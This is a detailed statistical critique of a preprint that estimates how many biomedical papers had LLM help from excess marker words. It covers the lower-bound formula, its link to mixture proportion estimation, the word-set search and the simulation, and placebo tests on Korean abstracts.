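These explanations affect the straight line differently. If an author deletes "delve" from a chatbot's draft, or a new model stops suggesting it, the word becomes rarer in LLM-assisted papers, but the frequency expected without LLMs does not change. The line is wrong only if people writing on their own also avoid the word. People do seem to avoid it in speech. In the last six months of the podcast data, "delve" was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology episodes and 35% below it in a sample from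 all categories.

The estimate of LLM use is too low in all of these cases. So of the two human reactions, only adopting LLM vocabulary could make the 89% too high.

### Are these effects smaller and slower?

Holzwarth and colleagues mention both reactions and say it is unclear which is stronger. They say they believe, however, that changes in human vocabulary are "smaller and slower" than the effects of direct LLM editing. Their wording is slightly more cautious than that of the 2025 study.

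There is good evidence that the effect is smaller for rare words. The use of "delve" rose 44% in science podcasts, while "delves" rose 28-fold in 2024 abstracts. If unaided authors had taken up the word at the podcasters' rate, they would account for less than 2% of the excess. "Underscore" provides even stronger evidence, because its use in podcasts declined after ChatGPT's release, while its frequency in papers at the human-computer interaction conference rose from 0.12 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 1.23 in 2026. People may find the word too formal to say aloud, but the contrast is hard to explain if the rise in papers came mainly from authors' own changing habits.

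Common words, which are important in full papers, are different. "These" was only about 1.5 times as frequent in December 2025 abstracts as the line predicted. If unaided authors had increased their use of it by 44%, that would explain more than 14 of the 17 points. Such a large increase is unlikely, because the effect in podcasts was concentrated in the words that ChatGPT favors most. For the top tenth of words by that measure, the extra growth works out at an average of about 3% a year. Three years at that rate would take "these" from 33% to 36%, explaining 3 of the 17 points. But this is only an illustration, since Yakura and colleagues removed very common words, including "these", before counting.

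The evidence for a slower effect is weaker. Podcasters were already saying "delve" noticeably more often in the first half of 2024, and the excess peaked around the middle of that year, at about the time LLM vocabulary was spreading rapidly through published papers. Scientists' own writing might change more slowly than speech, and review would delay its publication, but by December 2025 the effect had had three years to appear. Authors had also been reading more and more LLM-assisted papers.

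Holzwarth and colleagues find it reassuring that their estimates broadly agree with surveys in which researchers report their own LLM use. A more direct check would be to count marker words in recent papers known to have been written without an LLM and compare the result with the line. The preprint has no such sample, and one would be hard to assemble now, because authors who avoid LLMs may differ from other authors in how well they write English and how they feel about words like "delve".

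## From excess words to a share of papers

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", 17 percentage points more than the expected 33%. That gap is not the share of abstracts that had LLM help, because some LLM-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and others don't contain it.

The preprint's formula corrects for abstracts that would have contained the word anyway, but not for LLM-assisted abstracts that lack it. The result is therefore strictly a lower bound, although Holzwarth and colleagues use it as an estimate.

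### Deriving the formula

A share β of papers is LLM-assisted, and the remaining share, 1 − β, is not. Among the unassisted papers, a marker word has the expected frequency $p_{\text{human}}$. Among the assisted ones it has some higher frequency, $p_{\text{LLM}}$. The frequency in all papers together is the weighted average of the two:

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}.$$

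For example, if 40% of papers were assisted and a word appeared in 30% of unassisted papers and 80% of assisted ones, its overall frequency would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80% = 50%. The equation uses the frequency forecast for all papers as the frequency in unassisted papers, so it assumes that LLM users would otherwise have used marker words as often as everyone else.

Subtracting $p_{\text{human}}$ from both sides gives

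$$q - p_{\text{human}} = \beta\,(p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}),$$

and dividing by the bracket gives

$$\beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

The word counts give $q$ and the trend line gives $p_{\text{human}}$, but the data don't give $p_{\text{LLM}}$. Measuring it in chatbot-generated text is unreliable. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two research groups that used this method on computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated an LLM share of 35% and the other 18%.

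The preprint avoids the problem by using the one thing that is certain about $p_{\text{LLM}}$, which is that it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{1 - p_{\text{human}}} \;\ge\; \Delta.$$

The second inequality holds because dividing the gap Δ by a number between 0 and 1 can't make it smaller. So the *rescaled lower bound* in the middle is always at least as high as the plain frequency gap, which the 2025 study reported.

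For "these", the rescaled bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Out of 1,000 abstracts, about 330 would have contained "these" anyway, so an LLM could edit any of them without affecting the count. Of the other 670, 170 gained the word. If an LLM adds "these" to every abstract it edits, it edited 170 of the 670, or about 25%. It presumably edited 25% of the 330 as well. The gap doesn't include those 84 abstracts, and adding them raises the bound from 17% to 25%.

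Rescaling hardly changes the gap for rare words, but it matters more for common ones. It raises the gap by 1% for a word expected in 1% of papers and by about half for "these". For a word set expected in 84% of papers, it multiplies the gap by more than six.

### Counting the papers without markers

The formula is easier to understand in a slightly different form. The numerator, $\Delta = q - p_{\text{human}}$, is the same as $(1 - p_{\text{human}}) - (1 - q)$, so

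$$\frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}} = 1 - \frac{1-q}{1-p_{\text{human}}}.$$

Here $1 - q$ is the share of papers that contain none of the chosen words, and $1 - p_{\text{human}}$ is the share that would have contained none without LLMs. The formula therefore gives the proportional drop in marker-free papers from the expected level. The estimate of 89% for December 2025 means that there were only about 11 marker-free papers for every 100 the trend predicted.

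For example, the preprint compares countries using a set of 251 words. In 2025, about 84% of papers were expected to contain at least one of these words, but 95% did, and the preprint estimates an LLM share of 68% from this difference. Out of 1,000 papers, about 160 were expected to contain none of the words, but only 50 had none. That is 110 fewer than expected, or 69% of the 160.

The difference between 69% and the preprint's 68% is due to rounding. An observed frequency rounded to 95% could mean between 46 and 54 marker-free papers per 1,000. With 160 expected, the result could be anywhere from 66% to 71%.

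This example also shows why the plain gap is a poor measure for common words. The gap is only 11 points here, and it could not exceed 16 even if an LLM had edited every paper in the archive, because only 16% of papers would have contained no marker words without LLMs.

However, the rescaled figure rests on a fairly small number of papers. If 69% of the 1,000 papers were assisted, that is about 690 papers, of which about 580 would have contained a marker anyway. The word counts show a change only in the other 110, fewer than one in six of the assisted papers. The formula assumes that LLM use was as common among papers that would have contained a marker anyway as among the rest.

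The statement in the preprint's abstract that 89% of papers "show excess of LLM-associated vocabulary" is easy to misread, because the excess is in the collection as a whole. Most of the individual papers would have passed the same test without an LLM. The number of missing papers is also a net figure, since an LLM that shortens a sentence may delete the only marker in a paper, and such losses cancel some of the gains.

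### From a lower bound to an estimate

To see how far the bound can fall short, substitute the mixture equation for $q$:

$$\frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}} = \beta\,\frac{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}} = \beta\left[1 - \frac{1-p_{\text{LLM}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}\right].$$

The fraction in the square brackets compares how common marker-free papers are among assisted and unassisted papers. If they are a quarter as common among assisted papers, the formula gives three quarters of the true LLM share. It gives the full share only if every assisted paper contains a marker.

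Holzwarth and colleagues argue that their highest bounds typically come from word sets that appear in almost all papers, so $q$ is close to 1 and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ must be too. On that basis they write, "we assume that our lower bound is acceptably tight".

But for such sets $p_{\text{human}}$ is also close to 1, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how $1 - p_{\text{LLM}}$ compares with $1 - p_{\text{human}}$. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 papers are assisted and that a word set appears in 96% of assisted papers and 84% of unassisted ones. Then 36 assisted and 16 unassisted papers are marker-free, for a total of 52, whereas the trend predicted 160. The formula gives 1 − 52/160, or about 68%, which is 22 points below the true share of 90%, even though $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is only four points below its maximum.

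These invented numbers produce almost the same result as the real data for the 251-word set. In fact, many different LLM shares would produce the 50 marker-free papers per 1,000 that the preprint observed in 2025:

| LLM share (β) | Marker-free unassisted papers | Marker-free assisted papers | Assisted papers with a marker ($p_{\text{LLM}}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 77% | 37 | 13 | 98.3% |
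| 90% | 16 | 34 | 96.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 95% |

Any share from 69% to 100% fits the data equally well. $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is at least 95% in every row, so knowing it is close to 1 doesn't narrow the range.

The 77% in the table is the preprint's main estimate for 2025, which comes from the same papers but a larger set of words. If it is correct, the 68% from the smaller set was 9 points too low because just one in about 60 assisted papers contained none of the 251 words. Adding words reduces the number of such papers, which is a good reason to prefer large sets, but it also reduces the number of unassisted papers that contain no marker words.

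A bound based on a single word can be very loose. The word "these" alone gives a bound of 25%, while the preprint's estimate for all abstracts from December 2025 is 68%. Both figures can be correct if 58% of assisted abstracts contain "these".

### Light editing counts for less

The more of a paper an LLM changes, the more likely it is to add a marker word. A chatbot that rewrites 5,000 words will almost certainly add at least one word from a long list of markers, while one that corrects the grammar of a single paragraph may add none. Both papers are LLM-assisted, but the formula gives the lightly edited one less weight.

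More precisely, each assisted paper counts in proportion to the chance that the LLM would add a marker to a paper that otherwise had none. Suppose that, out of 1,000 papers, an LLM thoroughly rewrote 500, always adding a marker, and lightly edited another 400, adding one a quarter of the time. The formula gives 50% + 40%/4 = 60%, although 90% of the papers used an LLM.

If the light users in this example switched to thorough rewriting, the estimate would rise from 60% to 90% with no new users. Some of the increase in the preprint's estimates from 2024 to 2025 could have happened this way, because word counts alone can't show whether more people used LLMs or the same people used them more heavily.

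LLM-assisted text is also becoming less distinctive, which could hide some of the growth in LLM use. Saad and Ting estimate that assisted writing in astronomy papers contained marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. This decline matters less for a method that needs just one marker per paper, especially when the papers are long.

All of these effects make the formula's result lower than the true share or leave it unchanged. If the expected frequency is right and LLM users would otherwise have written like non-users, replacing $p_{\text{LLM}}$ with 1 can't make the 89% estimate too high.

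### Is the method unbiased and assumption-free?

The preprint calls its approach "unbiased" in the abstract and "assumption-free" in the introduction. In statistics, an estimator is unbiased if it gives the right answer on average over many repeated samples. This estimator is unbiased only if every assisted paper contains a marker. If some don't, its estimates are too low on average, and more data won't correct that.

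Saad and Ting describe the estimate as unbiased if the straight-line extrapolation is correct. That condition is not enough, because even a perfect forecast of $p_{\text{human}}$ would leave $p_{\text{LLM}}$ unknown.

"Assumption-free" is accurate only in that Holzwarth and colleagues did not need any LLM-generated text. This is an advantage, as the 35% and 18% for similar abstracts suggest. But they assume that their bound is tight, and in discussing limitations they call the accuracy of the expected frequency a "central assumption". It would be more accurate to call the result a lower bound that depends on a forecast.

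### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians call this kind of problem *mixture proportion estimation*. They have one sample from a known group and another that mixes that group with an unknown one, and they want to estimate each group's share of the mixture. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives the example of estimating what share of a product's reviews are positive from a sample of reviews already labeled positive. Here, the known group is unassisted writing, as projected from earlier years, and the mixture is everything published in 2025.

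Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, had already proved a general version of the preprint's bound. They consider any test that sorts items into "normal" and "novel", however unreliable it may be. If π is the true share of novel items in the mixture, then

$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{R_X}{1-R_0}.$$

$R_X$ is the share of the mixture that the test labels normal, and $R_0$, the false-alarm rate, is the share of normal items that it labels novel. If the test is whether a paper contains a marker word, then $R_X = 1 - q$ and $R_0 = p_{\text{human}}$, which gives the preprint's formula in its marker-free form.

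Blanchard and colleagues also show that without further assumptions, even an infinite amount of data can't determine π. Suppose that 70% of papers are assisted. Someone could claim that the share is 90%, and that in the additional 20% the LLM changed so little that the papers read exactly like unassisted ones. Word frequencies, sentence length, punctuation and anything else a computer could measure would be the same in both cases. The same argument works for any share from 70% to 100%.

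A longer word list or a better detector therefore can't fully remove the ambiguity. The preprint's two-standard-error range for December 2025, about 83% to 95%, applies to the lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a true share of 98%.

For the bound to become an exact answer, no part of the unknown group may look like a random sample of the known group. Zhu and colleagues call this condition *irreducibility*, and they also work out the error when it fails. In the notation used here, the lowest LLM share compatible with all the data is

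$$\beta_{\min} = \beta\,(1-\kappa),$$

where κ is the largest fraction of assisted papers that could pass as a random sample of unassisted ones. If κ is 10% and the true share is 90%, even a perfect analysis of the text can only establish 81%.

The expression resembles the earlier one for a single word set, with κ in place of the ratio of marker-free papers. That ratio is at least κ and can easily be larger. Researchers would get the exact answer only if κ were 0 and they had a test that fully separated the groups. A search through a limited number of word sets may not find such a test.

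The 89% estimate defines LLM assistance so broadly that κ is very unlikely to be zero. A paper counts as assisted even if a chatbot only corrected two commas, which leaves the vocabulary unchanged. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in detecting radioactive material. Background radiation often covers all the energies that a source such as cesium-137 emits, so no energy is unique to the source, and standard methods get the proportions wrong.

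When the data allow a range of answers, a convention can make the choice consistent. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) recommends choosing the largest possible share for the known group. Here the known group is unassisted papers, so the convention selects the smallest LLM share that explains the data. The error from this choice is small if only a few assisted papers look unassisted, but the convention provides no evidence that this is the case.

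### What could narrow the range

Additional information about some of the papers would help. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is enough to know, for one type of item, what fraction belongs to the known group. Marker-free papers are the obvious type to check. If a fraction $s$ of them is truly unassisted, then

$$\beta = 1 - s\,\frac{1-q}{1-p_{\text{human}}}.$$

With $s = 1$, this is the preprint's formula. Suppose a survey of people who wrote marker-free papers found that 40% had used an LLM, so that $s$ was 0.6. For the 251-word set, the LLM share for 2025 would then be 1 − 0.6 × 50/160, or 81%, compared with 69% from the preprint's formula. The preprint includes no such survey. Some respondents would not admit to using an LLM, which would push the result back toward the lower bound.

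Saad and Ting searched papers for sentences in which authors said that a language model had helped with the writing, and found 392 suitable papers from 2023 to mid-2026. These contained marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate, but neutral astronomy words such as "galaxy" at only 1.05 to 1.2 times. This let them measure real assisted writing instead of generating samples. A quick calculation comparing the excess in all papers with the excess in those declaring LLM use gives an LLM share of 61% for 2025. Their full model gives 54%.

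The weakness is that authors who declare LLM use may not be typical. The 2025 estimate rises by 22 points if they use markers twice as heavily as users who don't declare it, and falls by 4 if they use them half as heavily. Biomedical researchers could similarly check what share of papers declaring LLM use contain none of the preprint's marker words. That share would roughly estimate $1 - p_{\text{LLM}}$, which the preprint sets to zero.

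### Why the figure for 2024 abstracts rose from 13.5% to 31%

Kobak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The new preprint puts the figure at 31% for the same year, so the difference can't reflect growing LLM use. The two estimates are consistent because 13.5% is a lower bound.

According to 王's story, Kobak attributes the higher result to a more sensitive method that estimates LLM use directly, whereas the old one gave a lower bound. The new method is more sensitive, but its formula still gives a lower bound, though a higher one than before.

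Part of the increase comes from rescaling. The 13.5% was a plain frequency gap, and rescaling raises it by an amount that depends on the share of abstracts that would have contained the chosen words anyway. If that share was a third, 13.5% becomes 20%, and if it was half, 27%. Rescaling alone would give 31% only if the share was about 56%.

The new formula also favors different words. The plain gap is small for rare words, which even LLMs seldom use, and small again for very common ones, because few abstracts are left that could gain a marker. It is largest somewhere in between. The rescaled bound doesn't have this ceiling, so larger sets can do better. Imagine that 30% of abstracts are assisted and compare two word sets:

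| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in unassisted abstracts | 30% | 70% |
| Frequency in assisted abstracts | 75% | 97% |
| Plain gap | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Rescaled lower bound | 19% | 27% |

In this invented case, the choice of criterion doubles the reported figure for the same abstracts. Looking for the largest gap leads to the smaller set and 13.5%, while looking for the largest rescaled bound leads to the larger set and 27%, which is much closer to the true 30%.

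However, the 13.5% covers real abstracts from all of PubMed, while the 31% covers only those in the PMC sample, which probably leans toward journals with more LLM use. The expected frequencies also come from the newer five-year trend line.

Holzwarth and colleagues say their estimate differs from those of earlier studies because frequency gaps systematically underestimate LLM use. The mathematics supports this, and it is probably the main reason. But the preprint does not include the result of applying the old calculation to its own 2024 abstracts. If that result were well above 13.5%, the choice of papers or the new trend line would account for part of the increase.

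## Choosing the word set and testing the estimator

Pooling marker words raises the bound, because an LLM-assisted paper then needs to contain just one of them to count toward it. But rare words add little even in large numbers. When Holzwarth and colleagues pooled the 200 rarest markers in abstracts, the rescaled lower bound for December 2025 was 11%, less than half the 25% given by the word "these" alone.

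Including more common words raises the bound further, but the set can become too large. When almost every paper would contain at least one of its words even without LLMs, small errors in the expected frequency change the bound a lot.

Data from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* show both effects. Ahron Lee, its author, counted style words and short phrases in Korean abstracts from January to August 2026, using sets of increasing size. The last two columns are calculations from the published frequencies:

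| Words and phrases in the set | Expected frequency | Observed frequency | Plain gap | Rescaled bound | Change in the bound if the expected frequency is off by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 11.4% | 40.7% | 29.3 points | 33% | 0.8 points |
| 88 | 40.0% | 76.3% | 36.3 points | 61% | 0.7 points |
| 152 | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 points | 73% | 0.9 points |
| 197 | 90.0% | 97.9% | 7.9 points | 79% | 2.1 points |
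| 206 | 94.2% | 98.8% | 4.6 points | 79% | 3.6 points |

The plain gap peaks at 88 words and phrases and then falls sharply, while the rescaled bound keeps rising until it levels off at about 79%. Enlarging the set from 197 to 206 barely raises the bound but makes it much more sensitive to errors in the trend line. A good set is therefore large enough that most LLM-assisted papers contain a marker, but small enough that a fair number of unassisted papers contain none.

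### The threshold search

Holzwarth and colleagues sort the 379 markers by their frequency in 2024. A threshold $T$ then defines a set, which contains every marker with a frequency below $T$. Raising the threshold adds more common words and keeps all the rarer ones. The search works as follows:

1. Take 19 thresholds. Twelve are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the rest fill in the range between 0.03 and 0.7.
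2. For each threshold, find the observed frequency $q$ for 2025 and predict the expected frequency $p_{\text{human}}$ from the yearly data for 2018 to 2022.
3. Calculate the rescaled lower bound and its standard error.
4. Discard the threshold if the standard error is above 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, or if $p_{\text{human}}$ is 0.999 or more.
5. Keep the threshold with the highest remaining bound.
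6. Use the resulting word set for all other years and for single months.

The team runs this search separately for abstracts, for each section and for full papers. The 89% for December 2025 therefore comes from the set that gave the highest bound for full papers across 2025. Because the set is fixed, a rise from one month to the next can't come from a switch to different words. But the 2.5-point limit on the standard error then applies only to the yearly estimate for 2025. The standard error is 3 points for December 2025 and 5 points for 2023.

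### The standard error of the estimate

Both frequencies in the formula have some error. The observed frequency has the ordinary sampling variance of a proportion, $\operatorname{Var}[q] = q(1-q)/n$ for $n$ papers, and the variance of the expected frequency comes from the trend line. The *delta method* combines them by asking how much the result changes when each input changes slightly. It multiplies each variance by the square of the corresponding derivative:

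$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat\beta] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[q]}{(1-p_{\text{human}})^2} + \frac{(1-q)^2\,\operatorname{Var}[p_{\text{human}}]}{(1-p_{\text{human}})^4}.$$

The preprint omits the squares on the derivatives in this equation, which makes the second term negative. For "these" in December 2025, Lee calculated that the printed version gives a negative variance for any sample of more than 9,448 papers, which is impossible. Lee found that the code Holzwarth and colleagues released uses the squared version, so the omission is a misprint and does not affect the published standard errors.

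With samples this large, most of the uncertainty comes from the trend line. Since $(1-q)/(1-p_{\text{human}})$ equals $1-\hat\beta$, an error in the expected frequency changes the estimate by

$$\frac{1-\hat\beta}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

times as much. For the set of 251 words in full papers, this factor is 0.32/0.16, or 2. The published standard error of 2 points for that estimate thus implies an uncertainty of about one point in the expected frequency.

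The factor $1-\hat\beta$ also explains why the standard error for full papers falls from 5 points in 2023 to 4 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, even though the forecast reaches further ahead each year. The estimate rises from 19% to 77% over this period, so the factor drops from 0.81 to 0.23, which more than offsets the forecast's growing uncertainty. By a rough calculation, the standard error for 2023 should be 2.7 times that for 2025, close to the published ratio of 5 to 2.

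### The highest of 19 noisy values

If all 19 bounds were free of error, the highest would still be a lower bound on the LLM share. With noisy values, that is no longer guaranteed, because choosing the highest favors sets whose errors are positive. Suppose five sets all had a true bound of 75%, with independent errors of 2 points. The highest of the five would average about 77.3%.

The real effect is probably smaller than it would be if the sets' errors were independent. Each set contains all the words of the smaller ones, and every set is measured in the same papers, so their errors are similar. Many of the 19 sets also have bounds too low to be chosen. The search is also limited to those 19 sets, far fewer than if it could combine the 379 words freely.

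Some word sets can pass the limit on the standard error when they should fail, because an error estimated from five yearly values is itself uncertain. A set with a true standard error of 3.5 points can pass the 2.5-point limit if its five values happen to lie close to a straight line.

The December estimate uses the same words and the same years before ChatGPT, so it is not an independent check on the choice of word set either. If the search selected a set partly because the trend line predicted too low a frequency for 2025, the prediction for December 2025 is probably also too low.

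### The simulation

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on artificial data for which they knew the LLM share. They simulated 500 marker words, 100,000 texts from before LLMs and 100,000 from after, roughly the number of papers in one year of their sample.

Each word's frequency in unassisted texts came from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.02. This gives an average frequency of 4%, with nine out of ten words between about 0.7% and 9.5%. In LLM-assisted texts, each word was between 1.5 and 6 times as frequent. For each text and word, a separate random draw determined whether the text contained the word.

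The team varied the LLM share from 0 to 100% and applied the threshold search each time. The estimate was always within 2 percentage points of the true share. The largest plain frequency gap, the kind of measure the 2025 study of abstracts reported, was far too low as an estimate of that share.

A short calculation shows why the procedure does so well. Let λ be the average number of set words in an unassisted text, counting each word once, and let $k$ be the factor by which an LLM multiplies their frequencies. If the words are independent and each is fairly rare, the chance that an unassisted text contains none of them is about $e^{-\lambda}$. For an assisted text it is about $e^{-k\lambda}$. The share of the true value that the formula recovers is then

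$$1-\frac{1-p_{\text{LLM}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}} \approx 1-\frac{e^{-k\lambda}}{e^{-\lambda}} = 1-e^{-(k-1)\lambda}.$$

The average multiplier in the simulation is 3.75. The table compares it with the lowest one, 1.5:

| Average number of set words in an unassisted text (λ) | Unassisted texts with a marker | Share recovered if k = 3.75 | Share recovered if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 75% | 22% |
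| 1 | 63% | 94% | 39% |
| 2 | 86% | 99.6% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 92% |

At the average multiplier, if 86% of unassisted texts contain at least one word from the set, the estimate recovers almost the whole LLM share, because extremely few assisted texts lack a marker while 14% of unassisted texts have none. The search only has to find a set in this range, and 500 words allow many such sets.

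The real papers fit this pattern less closely. In the simulation, a set as common as the 251 words would recover about 99% of the LLM share, so a larger set could hardly improve the estimate. In the real papers, raising the threshold by two steps increased the 2025 estimate from 68% to 77%. If 77% is correct, the 251 words recovered only 88% of the true share. Either some assisted papers are harder to detect than the simulated ones, or part of the increase is error.

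### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation has no trend line. Its unassisted texts contain each word with the same probability before and after LLMs arrived, so the expected frequency is wrong only by sampling noise. For a set that appears in 84% of texts, that noise is about 0.1 percentage points, whereas the real forecast is off by roughly one point. If half of all texts are assisted and the expected frequency is 95%, a one-point error in that frequency shifts the estimate by 10 points. A set that common is therefore useless in practice, even though the smaller error in the simulation makes it safe there.

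In real papers, marker words also tend to occur together, because some authors write more elaborately than others. Suppose that without an LLM, half of authors would use an average of 0.5 words from the set and the other half would use 3.5. The overall average is 2, as in the third row of the table, but the formula recovers only 76% of the LLM share at the average multiplier. Most marker-free papers come from the plain writers, and about 15% of their papers would still contain no marker after an LLM had edited them. With a larger set, most of these would contain a marker, but the expected frequency would also rise, making the estimate less certain.

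There is some evidence of such clustering from before LLMs. Many Korean articles have both a Korean and an English abstract. Lee found that in 2018–2022, the odds that the Korean abstract contained a Korean marker were 1.6 to 1.9 times as high if the English one contained one of a set of English markers. Lee attributes this to differences between authors and between journals.

The simulation also leaves out light editing, since it gives every assisted text the full LLM vocabulary. Lee measured how much this matters by giving LLMs 100 Korean abstracts from 2019, 24 of which contained at least one of 47 marker words. After three models polished the abstracts without changing their content, the number was 26, 32 or 35, depending on the model. When two of these models rewrote the abstracts as if they were rough drafts, the numbers were 40 and 47.

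Applied to these numbers, the preprint's formula would estimate an LLM share of only 3% to 14% if an LLM had polished every abstract, and 21% to 30% if one had rewritten every abstract, although the true share is 100% in both cases. A larger set of words would give a better estimate, and a full paper gives an LLM many more chances to add a marker word.

Finally, the simulation assigns LLM use at random, but authors who would rarely use marker words without an LLM may be more likely to ask one for help, for example because English is not their first language. If 160 of 1,000 papers would contain no marker without LLMs, and LLMs helped with 80% of those 160 and 60% of the others, the true share would be 63%. But if every LLM-assisted paper gained a marker, the number of marker-free papers would fall by 80%, so the formula would give 80%. Unlike clustering and light editing, this unequal adoption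 makes the estimate too high.

The simulation therefore confirms that the search and the formula work when their assumptions hold. It can't show how accurate the 89% estimate is, because it leaves out the four main ways real papers could violate those assumptions.

### Placebo years and a test on Korean abstracts

Lee's study, a working paper from September 2026, tests the procedure on 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026 in journals in the Korea Citation Index. Most of the journals are in the humanities, social sciences, education and applied sciences. Korean verbs and adjectives take many different endings, so Lee counted dictionary forms instead of the words as printed.

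According to the paper, an AI agent wrote all the analysis code and the English text under Lee's direction. The code and frequency tables are public, so others can check the calculations. Lee's version of the preprint's method also reproduced the trend line that Holzwarth and colleagues published for the word "these".

Lee guarded against two kinds of error that the preprint did not test for in real papers. One is finding an excess when there is none. To check for this, Lee ran *placebo tests*, in which the method estimates LLM use for a year before ChatGPT. The correct estimate for such a year is zero, so any other result shows how large an error the trend line and the choice of words can produce.

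Words chosen because their frequency rose in a collection may have risen there partly by chance. Lee therefore divided 1,853 journals into two halves, chose the marker words in one half and measured their frequency in the other. Splitting by journal is better than splitting by abstract, which would put similar abstracts from the same journal in both halves.

For Lee's main measure, the plain frequency gap of a word set, the placebo tests gave values between −0.8 and 2.9 points. The gaps after ChatGPT were much larger, at 7.8 points in 2024, 20.6 in 2025 and 33.0 in 2026. No word passed the selection rules in 2023. The choice of halves made little difference. In 100 random splits, the 2026 gap had a median of 32.4 points, and 90% of values were between 31.2 and 33.8.

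Lee then applied the preprint's estimator to the same abstracts. In one version, the half of the journals used to select the words also determined the threshold. In the other, the threshold was the one that gave the highest bound in the half used for the estimate, which is closer to what Holzwarth and colleagues did:

| Year | Plain gap | Preprint's estimator, threshold from the other half | Preprint's estimator, threshold from the same half |
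|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2025 | 20.6% | 41.9% | 48.6% |
| 2026 (January to August) | 33.0% | 72.1% | 81.1% |

The estimator more than doubles the plain gap in 2025 and 2026. For 2026, rescaling raises the gap for Lee's original 47-word set from 33.0% to 45.3%. The rest of the increase comes from using a larger set of 114 words.

Choosing the threshold in the same half of the journals used for the estimate adds 6.7 points in 2025 and 9.0 in 2026. Part of this increase is upward bias from taking a maximum, and part is ordinary variation between the halves. The 2026 estimate of 81.1% comes from a word set with an expected frequency of 94.0%, where a one-point error in that frequency shifts the estimate by 3.1 points. For the 72.1% estimate, the expected frequency is 69.5% and the same error shifts the estimate by 0.9 points. In the other half of the journals, the sets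 behind the two higher estimates have standard errors of 4.0 points for 2025 and 3.4 for 2026, so both would have failed the preprint's limit of 2.5 points.

The upward bias in the 89% estimate is probably smaller, because Holzwarth and colleagues took their word list from an earlier study and had about 133,000 papers a year, compared with 16,000 to 20,000 abstracts in each of Lee's halves. They could measure the bias by repeating the search on half of their journals, but this would not remove errors that affect all journals alike, such as a change in writing style during the pandemic.

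Lee's placebo tests of the preprint's estimator are less informative than those of the plain gap. For nine of the ten combinations of pre-ChatGPT years tested, no word met Lee's normal selection rules, so the estimator could not produce an estimate. The estimate for the tenth was 0.6%. When Lee admitted any style word that had become more common, the ten estimates ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%.

The Korean estimates for 2025 and 2026 are far above that range, so ordinary drift is unlikely to explain them. However, the 2025 estimate requires predicting three years ahead, which only one of the ten tests did, and the 2026 estimate requires predicting four years ahead, which none did. The 2024 estimate of 9.3% is too close to the range to be a reliable measure of LLM use, as Lee acknowledges.

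These results support the basic method in a very different language, but they can't confirm the 89% estimate. The Korean abstracts are short and mostly come from other fields, and nobody knows how many of them had LLM help. A placebo test on biomedical papers would be more relevant, but Holzwarth and colleagues do not report one. They have about 408,000 suitable papers from before 2017 that they left out of the analysis. If there are enough for each year, a line fitted to 2012–2016 could predict the frequencies for 2019, the same three-year step as from 2022 to 2025. Neither the pandemic nor ChatGPT could affect the result, because both came after 2019. The test would show how large the error usually is for the word sets behind the 89%, but it could not detect a change in unaided writing after 2022.

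## Full-length papers, where almost every paper contains a marker

The 89% is the highest of the estimates that Holzwarth and colleagues give for abstracts, single sections and full papers:

| Text | Median length in words | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Introduction | 595 | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |
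| Results | 1,852 | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Full paper | 5,156 | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The standard errors are 1 to 3 percentage points, except for full papers in 2023 and 2024, where they are 5 and 4 points. "Full paper" excludes the abstract, so a paper whose authors used an LLM only for the abstract does not add to the 89%.

Longer texts tend to give higher estimates, partly because they have more places where an author could have used an LLM. If an author asks a chatbot to improve only the Introduction, the paper counts as LLM-assisted in the rows for the Introduction and the full paper but not in the others. An LLM is also more likely to add a marker word when it edits a longer text, so the method misses fewer lightly edited texts.

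Length can't explain all the differences in the table, though. Results is the longest of the four sections, but its December estimate is 20 points below the Discussion's. The abstract is by far the shortest text, but its estimate is higher than those for three of the four sections.

### Passages of equal length

To compare the parts of a paper on equal terms, Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage, or *crop*, from each text and repeated the analysis. They used shorter texts whole.

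| Source of the crop | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 10% | 32% | 54% | 67% |
| Introduction | 10% | 30% | 48% | 59% |
| Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| Results | 8% | 20% | 35% | 46% |
| Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Full paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

Cropping hardly changes the estimates for abstracts, because a crop covers all or most of a typical abstract. It lowers the December estimates by 10 points for the Discussion and 22 points for Methods.

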